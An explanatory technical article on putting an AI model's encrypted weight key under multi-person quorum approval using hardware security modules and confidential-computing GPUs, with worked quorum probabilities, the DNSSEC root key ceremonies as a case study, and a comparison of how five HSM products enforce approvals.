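# Hardware security modules and confidential-computing GPUs as enforcement points for quorum approval of AI models

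## What it means to put a model's key under a quorum

A quorum rule, also called an M-of-N rule, requires at least M of N named approvers to agree before an action is possible. A bank vault that opens only for two people with two keys is a simple example. For an AI model, the owner would encrypt the file of numbers that makes the model work, and a server could decrypt it and run the model only after enough approvers had agreed.

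Two kinds of hardware could enforce such a rule. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them internally under its own access rules, and many HSMs can require approval from M of N people. Confidential-computing servers have processors and GPUs that isolate a running program from the machine's administrators and produce signed evidence of which program is running. These servers can run a large model, which an HSM cannot, but they have no built-in way to collect approvals.

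### Why a key can stand in for a model

A trained model consists of an architecture, which is the order and layout of its mathematical operations, and weights, the numbers those operations use. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. To run the model on an input, which is called inference, a computer combines the input with the actual values of the weights. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. So anyone with a readable copy of the model and enough computing power can run it, and the developer has no technical means of stopping them.

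In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research institute RAND wrote that an attacker who compromises the weights gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Part of the reason is that a developer's filters and monitoring are usually part of its own service, so a thief who runs the weights elsewhere avoids them. The thief also avoids the cost of training. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview about models now several generations old, Nevo cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4. Generating 1,000 tokens (word fragments) with a large language model usually cost less than half a cent.

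A thief who steals an encrypted model also needs the key to use it. Consider a government body that runs a model of about 400 GB on a server with eight GPUs. Any three of its five named approvers must agree before the model runs. An operator runs the server and the building, with administrator rights and physical access. The body encrypts the weights with a standard symmetric cipher such as AES-256, which uses a 32-byte key. Guessing the key would mean searching through 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, so the body can keep the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. It must now guard the key most closely, which is about twelve billion times smaller than the model.

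Putting the key under a quorum works only if no readable copy of the model exists elsewhere. Anyone who finds a forgotten unencrypted backup, or an unencrypted copy on the machines that trained the model, can use it without the quorum's approval. Encryption also comes too late for weights that a developer has already published, since developers lose control at publication (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Even if every copy is encrypted, a thief can store the file for years and wait for the key to leak or the cipher to fail.

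The key's small size is also a drawback, because a bandwidth limit gives it almost no protection. Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a large file takes a long time to steal. At a cap of one megabyte per second, 400 GB would take more than four and a half days to leave. A 32-byte key fits in a single network packet, or on a slip of paper as 64 characters, though the thief still needs the encrypted file.

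For this reason no person should hold the key in readable form, and the usual arrangement has two keys. The weight key encrypts the weights. A wrapping key encrypts only the weight key and stays inside an HSM or a key-management service, which uses keys on behalf of authorized callers. The HSM therefore processes the 32-byte weight key instead of 400 GB of weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this changes the condition for decryption from "knowing the key" to having authorization under the service's policy. An organization can write that policy to require, for example, three-of-five approval.

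### Why require several people's consent

The political argument comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025). Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose reluctance to follow unlawful orders has checked power throughout history. The paper warns that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to them, and so need far fewer people's cooperation. A quorum on the model's key would restore a little of that need. In the government example, a leader who wanted to run the model would still have to persuade three people out of five.

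The paper proposes similar measures. Developers could require several parties to approve access to models that lack safety guardrails. Militaries could design large groups of autonomous weapons so that orders take effect only after several people approve them, with more approvers for larger changes in objectives. The paper also calls for security measures that hold against a developer's most senior executives, who might otherwise demand access.

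A leader strong enough to misuse the model may also be strong enough to abolish the quorum or fill it with loyalists. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that other powerful people can resist the removal and that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. This argument is plausible if the quorum's members report to different institutions, but weak if one person can dismiss all five. A quorum also doesn't protect against a model that its developers have secretly trained to serve one person, because three honest approvers would unlock it like any other model.

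Security engineers arrived at a similar rule to guard against corrupt or compromised employees. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called "two-party control" necessary for securing advanced AI systems. In the design it described, nobody has standing access to critical systems. An employee who needs access must ask a coworker and give a business reason, and the access lasts for a limited time. In May 2025 Anthropic reported two-party authorization for access to model weights, one of more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Requiring a coworker's consent is a good defense against one bad employee, but it works less well against an instruction from the top of the company, because both employees answer to the same management.

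*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a draft standard, makes the practice a requirement. It specifies protections that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels in the 2024 RAND report. The draft builds on a catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute NIST. One of these, AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", requires two authorized people to approve certain privileged commands before they execute, and each organization chooses the commands. Thiergart and colleagues direct that choice toward operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them. They reason that private companies can vet staff only to a limited depth, so the system should not depend on any one person's honesty. NIST also advises organizations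 to consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and to weigh the delay where safety calls for an immediate response.

For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian, someone cleared at the highest of the draft's five personnel levels. The government body's three-of-five rule exceeds the required number of approvers, but it meets the custodian condition only if at least three of the five are custodians. With fewer, three non-custodians could approve an operation by themselves.

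The draft allows two means of enforcement. The first is split knowledge, where each person holds only part of the secret, usually through Shamir's secret sharing. For a three-of-five rule, a program sets the key as the constant term of a random quadratic polynomial and gives each approver a different point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore the key, while two leave every possible key equally likely. But a machine that rebuilds the key then holds all of it, so whoever controls the machine can copy the key. The second is a multi-party authorization workflow, where the key stays whole inside a device that acts only after receiving enough approvals.

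### What the server has to prove

Since an HSM cannot run the 400 GB model, the weight key has to reach a server that can. On an ordinary server, this would give the operator access to the model. *Security Model*, a documentation page from the AI company Cohere, describes the infrastructure provider as able to read anything in the host's memory unless the server uses confidential computing.

Confidential computing relies on the trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE, using processor features such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Inference runs mostly on GPUs, so the isolation has to extend to them. A confidential-computing GPU can isolate its memory from the host, encrypt its traffic with a confidential VM and attest its own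 state.

The hardware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into the TEE. Changing a single byte of that code changes the hash. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of a machine's measurements, which a service called the verifier checks against approved reference values. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also uses the word more loosely, for assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness. These assurances may inform an approver's decision, but they give a key service no evidence about the machine requesting a key.

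Attestation allows key release, in which a key service sends the weight key to a TEE in a form that only that TEE can read. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the TEE sends the key service an attestation that contains a temporary public key. The service verifies the attestation, unwraps the weight key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back, so an operator who intercepts the reply gets only ciphertext.

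Model builders have a commercial reason to want this. Some customers insist on running valuable models on infrastructure they control, and once the weights leave the builder's data center, the builder has no technical means of enforcing the contract. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one response, the Weight Custody Manifest from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE. The manifest is a signed file that names a model's weights and lists the conditions a server must prove it meets before it receives the key. OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. The public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it tests the decision logic but not the hardware.

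### Three checks that are easy to confuse

Calling a model "locked" can mean that the right people approved its use, that the right code is running, or that users can send it only permitted requests. A system can pass one of these checks while failing another.

An HSM verifies the approvers' credentials, counts them, and refuses to use the wrapping key until the count reaches three. Because it checks only credentials, a stolen smart card with its PIN counts as an approver. By itself, the HSM also has no information about the machine that will receive the weight key. If three approvers consent in good faith but the operator has replaced the serving program with one that copies the weights to a disk, the HSM still releases the key. The count also offers little protection if one person can change the rule. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a cloud administrator's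 account and edits the key service's policy to grant himself permission to decrypt.

Attestation can check what code is running. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE ran the manifest's reference software twice, once with the approved measurement and once with a modified one. The software released its placeholder key in the first run and refused in the second. But a matching measurement shows only that the code is what somebody expected. An approved program that contains a function for exporting weights would still pass attestation, so someone has to review the code before its measurement goes on the approved list. Attestation also doesn't show whether anyone consented to the key's release. Under a policy that checks only measurements, the operator could start the approved program at any time and receive the key without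 any approver knowing.

M-of-N cryptography does not close that gap unless people hold the shares. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for verifiable AI inference, splits the private key that protects users' requests and the model's outputs into n shares across a network of key services. Any t shares are enough to use the key. Each service releases its share only to an enclave that has proved through attestation that it runs authorized code. Machines hold all the shares and perform the same check on code, so no person decides whether a particular use of the key should go ahead.

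Neither an HSM nor attestation checks what a user asks the model to do. The key is released before the first request arrives, and a loaded model will process whatever the serving program passes to it. The approvers may have signed an approval statement that names the model, the code, the purpose and the expiry. The HSM can verify the signatures on that exact text, but it doesn't receive the prompts that follow. If the government body's approvers unlock the model to translate documents, neither device prevents an official from using it to draw up a list of political opponents.

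Only software inside the enclave can perform this check. For example, the serving program could refuse any request outside a list of approved tasks, or require fresh signatures from three approvers for a sensitive one. Because that program is part of the measurement, the verifier can withhold the key from a server that lacks the restriction. The approval then has to cover more than the weights. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a design for running privately owned model add-ons in a confidential VM. It extends approval to the public base model, the generation settings and the tokenizer, which converts text into the units a model processes, because the meaning of an input depends on these parts too.

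A program can enforce a list of tasks or a count of signatures exactly, but it can misjudge whether a request serves the approved purpose. Forethought points out that no sharp line separates some misuse in preparation for a coup from legal work such as lobbying, and that some patterns may become visible only across many sessions.

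## Choosing what needs approval and how many must agree

An organization can require approval when a server loads the weights, when a time-limited session begins or needs renewal, when someone sends a particular command, or when someone changes the code inside the enclave. Each choice prevents a different misuse and takes a different amount of the approvers' time. The organization must also set the number of approvers, N, and the number who must agree, M. A higher M makes misuse harder, but it also makes it more likely that the model will sit idle because too few approvers are available.

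### Loading, sessions, commands and code

Requiring approval to load the weights prevents a thief who has copied the encrypted file from using it. It also stops an operator from starting the model on a second server, or at a time nobody agreed to. If the government body restarts its server once a week and three approvers each spend ten minutes on the request, the approvals take only 26 person-hours a year. But once the model is loaded, the server needs no further approval until it restarts.

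A lease is permission to run a model that ends at a set time unless the quorum renews it, so approvers who learn of misuse can stop the model by not renewing. They can't stop misuse that finishes before the lease expires. At 50 requests a second, a one-day lease covers 4.32 million requests. Shorter leases leave less time for misuse but take more of the approvers' time. If three of five approvers must agree and each spends ten minutes per renewal, daily renewals take about 180 person-hours a year. Hourly renewals take about 4,400 and require three approvers to be awake at every hour of the night.

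Only approval of single commands lets people judge a particular use before it happens. An official who wanted the model to draw up a list of political opponents would have to submit that request to three people. But if three approvers each spent one minute on all 4.32 million daily requests, the work would take 216,000 person-hours a day, or a full eight-hour day for 27,000 people. Reviewing only the requests flagged by a filter would still take 216 person-hours a day if the filter flagged one in a thousand. If each of the five approvers could spare an hour a day, they could approve 100 commands at that pace, or one request in 43,200.

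Approvers can therefore vote on individual commands only when those commands are rare or high-consequence. For the government body, these might include running the model without its safety restrictions or connecting it to the population register. Forethought's proposals for multi-party approval also concern such rare decisions. An official could still split a forbidden task into many ordinary requests, none of which needs its own vote.

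Changes to the enclave's code need approval because the lease and the command list are both part of that code. An operator who alone controlled the verifier's approved list could admit a program that has neither. Code changes are rarer than commands, but each takes more than a minute to judge. If the body releases new code once a month and three approvers each spend a working day reviewing it, the reviews take 288 person-hours a year. Many approvers will not be able to read the code and will rely on an engineer who can. If all three rely on the same engineer, the decision depends on that engineer's judgment alone.

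The government body could combine all four. Approving ten single commands a day, at ten minutes per approver for each, would take about 1,800 person-hours a year, more than three times as much as the weekly loading, daily leases and monthly code reviews together. The length of the command list therefore largely determines the total time approvers spend.

### How many must agree

For a given N, raising M makes it less likely that dishonest approvers can act alone and more likely that honest ones can't assemble. The same formula gives both probabilities. If each of N people independently has some property with probability p, the chance that at least M of them have it is the sum, from k = M to k = N, of

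C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from N. Suppose that each of the five approvers is reachable 90% of the time. The chance of reaching at least three is 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵, or 99.1%. For compromise, the table uses p = 5%.

| Approvals required from five | Chance that enough approvers are reachable | Chance that enough approvers are compromised | Refusals that block an action |
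|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 22.6% | 5 |
| 2 | 99.95% | 2.3% | 4 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.12% | 3 |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% | 2 |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% | 1 |

Requiring four approvals instead of three makes a compromised quorum almost 40 times less likely. But if the body renews its lease every day, it would fail to reach a quorum on about 30 days a year instead of three days. Under a unanimity rule, it would fail on about 150 days a year.

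The last column follows from subtraction, because if N − M + 1 approvers refuse, only M − 1 remain, one short of the quorum. A higher M therefore makes it easier for anyone, including an attacker, to stop the model. Under a five-of-five rule, one compromised approver can block every action, and the chance that at least one of the five is compromised is 22.6%. Under a three-of-five rule, an attacker needs three approvers either to approve an action or to block it.

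Giving approvers more time can make a higher threshold practical. If they have two days to answer, and being unreachable on one day doesn't make them more or less likely to be unreachable on the other, each can be reached 99% of the time. The body can then meet a four-of-five rule 99.9% of the time. A code change can usually wait two days, so it could require four approvals while a daily lease requires three. An urgent security fix can't always wait, so the body would have to decide beforehand whether to run the old code or stop the model until a fourth approver answers.

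### Approvers who depend on the same person

These figures assume that the approvers fail independently. They don't if one official appoints all five or can dismiss them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this official wants to misuse the model and can replace the approvers or make them comply. The chance of a compromised quorum is then at least 5%, compared with 0.12% if they failed independently. Raising M doesn't reduce this risk, because the official can control all five approvers.

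The risk also depends on how many approvers the official controls. If he controls only two of the five, he still needs one more, and the chance of a compromised quorum is about 0.8%. If he controls three, it rises to about 5.1%. So no single official should be able to appoint or dismiss M or more approvers. To prevent one official from blocking every approval, none should control N − M + 1 or more either. Under a three-of-five rule, both limits allow at most two approvers per official.

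Approvers can share other weaknesses, such as an IT department that manages all their phones. A single event can also make them all unreachable. If such an event occurs on 1% of days, the quorum will fail on at least 1% of days, however reliable each approver is.

### The quorum on the internet's root key

Since 2010, a quorum has guarded a key that much of the internet relies on. The Domain Name System (DNS) lets computers find the server behind a name such as google.com. Extensions called DNSSEC add digital signatures so that software can detect altered records. These signatures form a chain that ends in one key, the root key signing key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names, manages this key through an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, which keeps it in HSMs at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

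About every three months, people from around the world meet at one of the sites for a "key ceremony", where they use the root key to sign the working keys for the next quarter. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, uses those keys for its routine signing. The quorum therefore approves about three months of signing at a time rather than each signature. A typical ceremony takes three to four hours, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. With the minimum of seven people, four ceremonies a year take roughly 100 person-hours, not counting travel.

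Under PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), activating an HSM takes three of seven Crypto Officers, who are outside experts from the internet's technical community. Each officer has a physical key to a deposit box at the site that holds the material for activating the HSM. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness must together open the safe room, and two safe controllers must give access to the safes, so activation takes at least seven people in four roles. A separate group of seven Recovery Key Share Holders protects the backup, and five of them must combine their shares to rebuild the key that encrypts it.

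PTI chose these combinations so that, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of a colluding group is below one in a million. The officers alone would not meet that target, because the chance that at least three of seven are dishonest is 0.38%. That is about three times the figure for three of five, since a larger group includes more possible conspirators. But three of seven are easier to assemble, and if each officer is reachable 90% of the time, at least three will be available 99.98% of the time. The other four people required provide most of the protection. With one particular administrator, one particular witness and two candidates for each safe controller's post, the chance that all the necessary people are dishonest falls to about one in 11 million. This calculation also assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of the others'.

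In February 2020 a broken safe lock delayed a root KSK ceremony in El Segundo, a problem that counting approvers would not have predicted. Kim Davies, who heads IANA, describes the failure in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*. Maintenance workers were upgrading the lock the day before the ceremony when the bolt stopped moving, although the lock still accepted the combination. Drilling it open took about 20 hours over two days, partly because the drilling set off the lock's defenses. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020), Davies raised the possibility of moving to PTI's complete replica of the facility in Virginia, but the ceremony stayed in California. In *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020), he set the new start for midnight UTC on 16 February, 75 hours late. The team reserves a standby day after each ceremony and had never needed it in the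 previous ten years.

A three-day delay did no harm because the existing signatures were valid for weeks longer. The government body can give itself the same margin by requesting a renewal well before the lease ends.

### How the pandemic changed who held the keys

The next ceremony was due in April 2020, when the officers could no longer travel. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) set out four options, from best to worst. Option A was to hold the ceremony as planned. Option B was to use only people based in the United States, who included three of the seven officers for the Virginia site. The ceremony required three, so one illness would have stopped it. Option C was to hold the ceremony in El Segundo without the required officers in the room. Option D was to stop signing the root zone and ask operators around the world to turn off DNSSEC checks. Without new signatures, those checks would have started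 to fail in July, and ICANN expected internet address lookups to fail widely.

IANA had already raised the idea of using the officers' credentials without the officers present, on a mailing list for DNS engineers. In the thread *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020), Sergey Myasoedov objected that this would "shatter confidence" in the model of community representatives. Davies replied that confidence should not rest on the representatives alone, since outsiders could watch the process and an independent firm audited it. Both had a point, because outside observers can see what happens in the room but, unlike the representatives, can't withhold a credential.

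ICANN chose option C. Its staff had considered drilling open the deposit boxes, as The Register (2020) reported, but after February's trouble with the safe they asked the officers for their keys instead. Four officers handed over their credentials. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that each set went to a different staff member in the Los Angeles area. On 23 April, seven people met at the facility and the officers took part remotely. They produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so nobody would have to meet again that year.

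The HSM still received its three sets of activation material. But before April, three people from outside ICANN had to come to the room and open their boxes. Now ICANN's own employees had enough keys to open the boxes, and ICANN could instruct or dismiss all of those employees. Dividing the keys among them protected mainly against a single dishonest employee. ICANN acknowledged that the arrangement might weaken trust, and relied on the outside auditor, a live broadcast and the officers' chance to interrupt if they had concerns.

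Those substitutes work better for the root key than they would for an AI model. The root key's signatures are public, so experts anywhere can check which keys it signed at the ceremony. A government body that runs a model on confidential documents could broadcast the model being loaded, but it couldn't publish every later request and answer.

ICANN also changed the rules that bound it. On 6 April, ten days before the board's vote, an internal policy committee revised the Practice Statement to permit the new options. The committee is made up of PTI and ICANN representatives, and under the current statement its urgent amendments take effect on publication. ICANN consulted the officers, but they had no vote on the committee. For the government body, any change to the three-of-five rule or the list of approvers should therefore also need the quorum's approval.

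ICANN's board extended the emergency arrangements through 2021, with another nine months of signatures to be produced at the next ceremony (*Approved Board Resolutions*, 2020). It described the feedback on the April ceremony as uniformly positive. Before the October 2021 ceremony, APNIC's *DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 43* (2021) reported that three officers were due to attend in person again. A fourth would take part remotely as a backup and had already sent IANA a deposit-box key in a tamper-evident bag.

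PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) still allows the exception. If the officers can't attend and there is no time to reschedule, staff film the event and drill open the boxes, or the officers send their keys in advance. If neither site is accessible, PTI creates a temporary root key in another HSM. Drilling works because the officers' activation material is already inside PTI's building. The government body could avoid this weakness by having each approver keep a smart card off site. Losing the card would then make an approver unavailable, and an approver could still recreate the 2020 arrangement by lending the card and PIN to an assistant before a holiday.

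In 2026 the ceremonies are held quarterly. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) lists a completed ceremony in Culpeper on 12 November, which covered the first quarter of 2027. ICANN had replaced the root key on 11 October. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, the switch went to plan, although ICANN was still assessing reports of some affected systems. ICANN intends to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. At the November ceremony, the team ran separate signings for continuing the replacement, extending the current phase and backing out. The quorum could thus approve the fallback plans at the same meeting, which reduces the need for an emergency meeting later.

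IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 Crypto Officers, seven for each site, along with seven Recovery Key Share Holders and 12 backup representatives. IANA invites them after reviewing statements of interest, and bars anyone directly affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. The 2020 arrangement suspended this separation. The wide spread of nationalities also has a drawback, since only one of the seven officers for the Virginia site is now listed as American. Unless others live in the United States, a repeat of option B would fall two officers short, and ICANN would again have to consider asking officers for their keys.

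## Setting up M-of-N approval in a hardware security module

HSM makers use the term M-of-N for two mechanisms. Some devices split a secret among the approvers and act when enough of the pieces are combined. Others store each approver's public key and count valid signatures on a request. Products also differ in whether approval unlocks a single use of a key, a login that lasts for months, or only the recovery of a destroyed device. A government body could therefore buy an HSM with a three-of-five quorum and still let one person decrypt the weight key.

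### Splitting a secret among the approvers

The standard way to split a secret is Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. A small three-of-five example shows the arithmetic. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The secret is 13. A program picks two random numbers from 0 to 16, here 10 and 2, and forms

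f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x²

Approver number x receives the share f(x). For approver 1, the sum is 13 + 10 + 2 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. The five shares are (1, 8), (2, 7), (3, 10), (4, 0) and (5, 11). The program then erases the polynomial.

Approvers 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret because every quadratic a + bx + cx² satisfies

3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = a

The terms in b add up to 3 − 6 + 3 = 0, and the terms in c add up to 3 − 12 + 9 = 0. With shares of 8, 7 and 10, the result is 3 × 8 − 3 × 7 + 10 = 13. Any other three approvers get the same result with different multipliers. For approvers 2, 4 and 5, the multipliers are 9, 12 and 14, and 9 × 7 + 12 × 0 + 14 × 11 = 217, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17.

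Suppose only approvers 1 and 2 pool their shares. They can work out that the secret is 3 + f(3), but they don't know f(3). If it is 0, the secret is 3. If it is 1, the secret is 4, and so on through all 17 possibilities. Because the program chose its coefficients at random, each possibility is equally likely. The pair therefore knows no more about the secret than someone with no shares, and more computing power doesn't help. The program must be able to choose zero as a coefficient. If it never used zero as the coefficient of x², the pair could rule out 9, the secret that lies on the straight line through their two points. Real systems work the same way, with numbers large enough to hide a 32-byte key.

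In an HSM, the shares sit on smart cards or USB devices, and the HSM combines them internally, usually to produce a login credential or a key that encrypts other keys rather than the wrapping key itself. This protects the secret well but records little about what the approvers agreed to. A share is the same number every time, so the HSM receives the same information whether a card is inserted for a routine test or to run the model.

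### Counting signatures on a request

Approvers can instead sign an approval token. Each approver first creates a key pair, keeps the private key and registers the public key with the HSM. An officer then asks the HSM for a token and sends it to colleagues, who sign it with their private keys on their own computers. The officer submits the signatures, and the HSM checks and counts them. Amazon Web Services documents this procedure for managing users with an older command-line tool for its CloudHSM service.

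That token is valid for one operation. In AWS's example, an officer with an approved token creates a user, then tries to delete that user and receives an error. The token also becomes invalid when the officer's session ends, but it still works after the "token validity" countdown displayed by the tool reaches zero. The requesting officer's own signature counts toward the quorum, so a quorum of two requires only one colleague to agree.

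The token's contents determine what a signature authorizes. In AWS's older tool, the token lists an ID, a type of service, a node, a key handle and a user. It has no field for the model's purpose or the code that will run it. *Smart Key Attributes*, the Swiss HSM maker Securosys' documentation of its approval feature, describes a token that contains the data the HSM will process: the message to sign, the ciphertext to decrypt or the encrypted key to unwrap. Three signatures on a request to unwrap one weight key therefore can't be used to unwrap another.

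An encrypted weight key looks like random bytes, so approvers can't recognize it by sight. They need a device to match it to the approval statement. If the requester's laptop does the matching, whoever controls the laptop can show approvers one statement while getting them to sign for something else.

Someone could also submit the same signatures twice. Binding a token to one payload doesn't prevent this, and for a weight key the second use is as harmful as the first because it delivers the same key to whoever asks. Securosys documents a time limit for approvals but no rule that an approval works only once. Under its *Authorization Policy*, a limit of zero means the approval never expires. The government body should set a limit of a few minutes and test whether the HSM accepts the same approvals again. The sample in Securosys' *Create Policy based key* sets a ten-minute limit and a quorum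 of one, so a builder who copies it unchanged gets no protection against a single dishonest approver.

### What the quorum controls in five products

In Microsoft's Azure Managed HSM, the quorum controls only recovery. The customer creates at least three RSA key pairs and chooses how many of them recovery will require. The service uses Shamir's scheme to encrypt the "security domain", a file that contains what the customer needs to rebuild the HSM after a disaster. According to Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*, separate roles determine who can perform each cryptographic operation. With a three-of-five quorum, disaster recovery would require three keys, but a single account with the right role could still decrypt the weight key.

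Luna HSMs from the French company Thales can require a quorum at login. According to Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication*, the HSM can split the secret for a role across up to 16 USB devices called PED keys. One such role is the Crypto Officer, who uses and manages keys. To log in to the role, a set number of holders must present their PED keys. The role then has access to the keys in its partition, a separate section of the HSM.

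Entrust's nShield HSMs require a quorum to load particular keys. The customer assigns these keys to a set of smart cards, called an Operator Card Set, and the HSM can load them only after reading enough of the cards. By default, the keys stay in the HSM's memory until someone removes the last card. With a "persistent" card set, they stay until the application disconnects, a time limit passes, or someone clears or switches off the HSM. The customer can't change this setting after creating the cards, according to Entrust's *nShield Security World v13.9.6 Management Guide* (2026). The government body should choose a non-persistent card set and add a time limit, an option described in Entrust's *Operator Card Sets (OCS)*.

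While the last card remains in the reader, the application can use the loaded key any number of times. Entrust acknowledges that its system cannot prevent an authorized user from using a key fraudulently. Some applications accept only one-card quorums, and PKCS #11, the standard interface between applications and HSMs, does not support larger ones. Entrust supplies an extension that adds this support, so the body should check that its key-release software works with the extension before buying cards.

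CloudHSM applies its quorum to specific operations. In 2025, AWS listed six for keys: wrap, unwrap, share, unshare, set-attribute and sign. That list doesn't include decrypt, and a newer AWS document, *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI*, describes the coverage in the same terms and doesn't mention decryption either.

Signing is the only usage operation on the 2025 list, so a usage quorum probably doesn't cover decryption. A builder could easily miss this, because each key has separate quorum values for "management" and "usage", and decryption sounds like usage. An example in AWS's *Generate a symmetric AES key with CloudHSM CLI* sets a usage quorum of two on a key that can decrypt. If the government body encrypted the weight key as ordinary data under such a key, one logged-in user could probably decrypt it without approval. The body should instead create a wrapping key that can unwrap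 but not decrypt, and set its management quorum to three. Unwrapping the weight key and later changing the wrapping key's attributes would then need three approvals each. Both quorum values are zero in AWS's examples that leave them out.

When CloudHSM unwraps the weight key, it creates a new key inside the HSM with its own quorum values. AWS's *Reference for CloudHSM CLI commands* shows that exporting a key can require separate approvals for the wrapping key and the key being exported, each only if that key's management quorum is above one. If three approvers agree to unwrap the weight key but the user who runs the command gives the new key a quorum of zero, that user could then export it alone under another wrapping key. The unwrapped weight key therefore needs a quorum of three as well.

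Securosys applies its quorum to every use of a protected key, including decrypting and unwrapping. Each key has four rules, which set the approvals required to use the key, change the rules, block the key and unblock it. The government body could let any one approver block the key after an alarm and require three to unblock it. The rules can also combine groups of approvers, so the HSM could enforce the SL5 draft's requirement for a custodian's approval. If two of the five approvers are custodians, the rule could accept either one custodian and two others, or both custodians and one other.

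According to Securosys, an empty rule imposes no condition. If the body required three approvals for using the key but left the rule for changes empty, someone with access to the HSM could remove the requirement and then use the key. A key created without a policy cannot be given one later. Securosys' *Glossary* defines the feature for private keys, so the wrapping key would have to be a key pair. Anyone could then encrypt a weight key with the public half, but decrypting it would require the quorum's approval.

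| Product | What the quorum controls | Is an approval tied to one operation on one key? | How often can someone use one approval? | Second route to the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Managed HSM | Recovery of the whole device | No | Using a key needs no quorum | One administrator can download the recovery file again under new keys |
| Thales Luna | Login to a role | No | Without limit until logout or restart, or longer with cached credentials | Cloning or restoring to another HSM |
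| Entrust nShield | Loading the keys of one card set | No, any operation the loaded keys permit | Without limit until someone removes the card or time runs out | Administrator cards can move keys to a new card set |
| AWS CloudHSM | Administration and six key operations, not including decrypt | The token names a service and a key | Once for user management in the older tool; test it for keys | Restoring a backup with weaker administrative rules |
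| Securosys Primus | Every use of a protected key | Yes, the token contains the data | Possibly again until the time limit | An empty rule for changes, or a backup if the maker's procedure allows it |

Securosys comes closest to meeting the government body's needs, because three people can approve the unwrapping of one particular weight key. CloudHSM can also work if the body disables decryption and sets a quorum on both keys. An nShield would suit a body whose approvers can attend every release. With Luna or Azure, the body would need separate software to count approvals for each release, and whoever controlled that software could skip the count.

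### Why approval at login is too weak

HSM makers traditionally designed their devices to prevent anyone from copying a key out. As Securosys points out, anyone with access to such an HSM can still use the key, and the application has to decide whether each use is legitimate. Securosys has an interest in this criticism because it sells an alternative, but Thales' own documentation supports the point.

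On a Luna, a customer can "activate" the Crypto Officer role. The quorum presents its PED keys once, the HSM caches the secret, and applications can then log in with a password. If the HSM runs for 90 days without restarting, software with the password can use the wrapping key at any time in that period. A restart normally clears the cached secret, so the quorum must present its keys again. But Thales offers Auto-Activation, which preserves the login for up to two hours, so the HSM can resume work after a short power cut without any approver.

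A login quorum might be acceptable for a key whose misuse the owner can detect and reverse. If someone signs malicious software, for instance, the owner can revoke the signing key and warn users. But one unapproved use of a wrapping key is enough to expose the weight key. Whoever obtains the weight key can decrypt every copy of the model encrypted under it, and a new key won't protect copies already stolen.

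A similar arrangement protects the internet's root key because staff take the HSM out of its safe only for a witnessed ceremony and return it afterwards. The government body could follow the same routine if it loaded its model once a week. An HSM that stays connected to a network and serves automated requests would lose most of that protection.

Thales has a separate feature that attaches authorization to individual keys. Thales' *Per-Key Authorization API* describes it as a way for applications to meet European electronic signature rules, under which one person should have "sole control" of a key. A body considering Luna should ask Thales whether this feature can require several people's approval, since sole control is a different goal from a quorum.

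### Backups, recovery and firmware

An HSM needs a backup, because a destroyed wrapping key would leave the encrypted model unusable. But if the backup can be restored under a weaker approval rule, people who meet that rule can bypass the stronger one.

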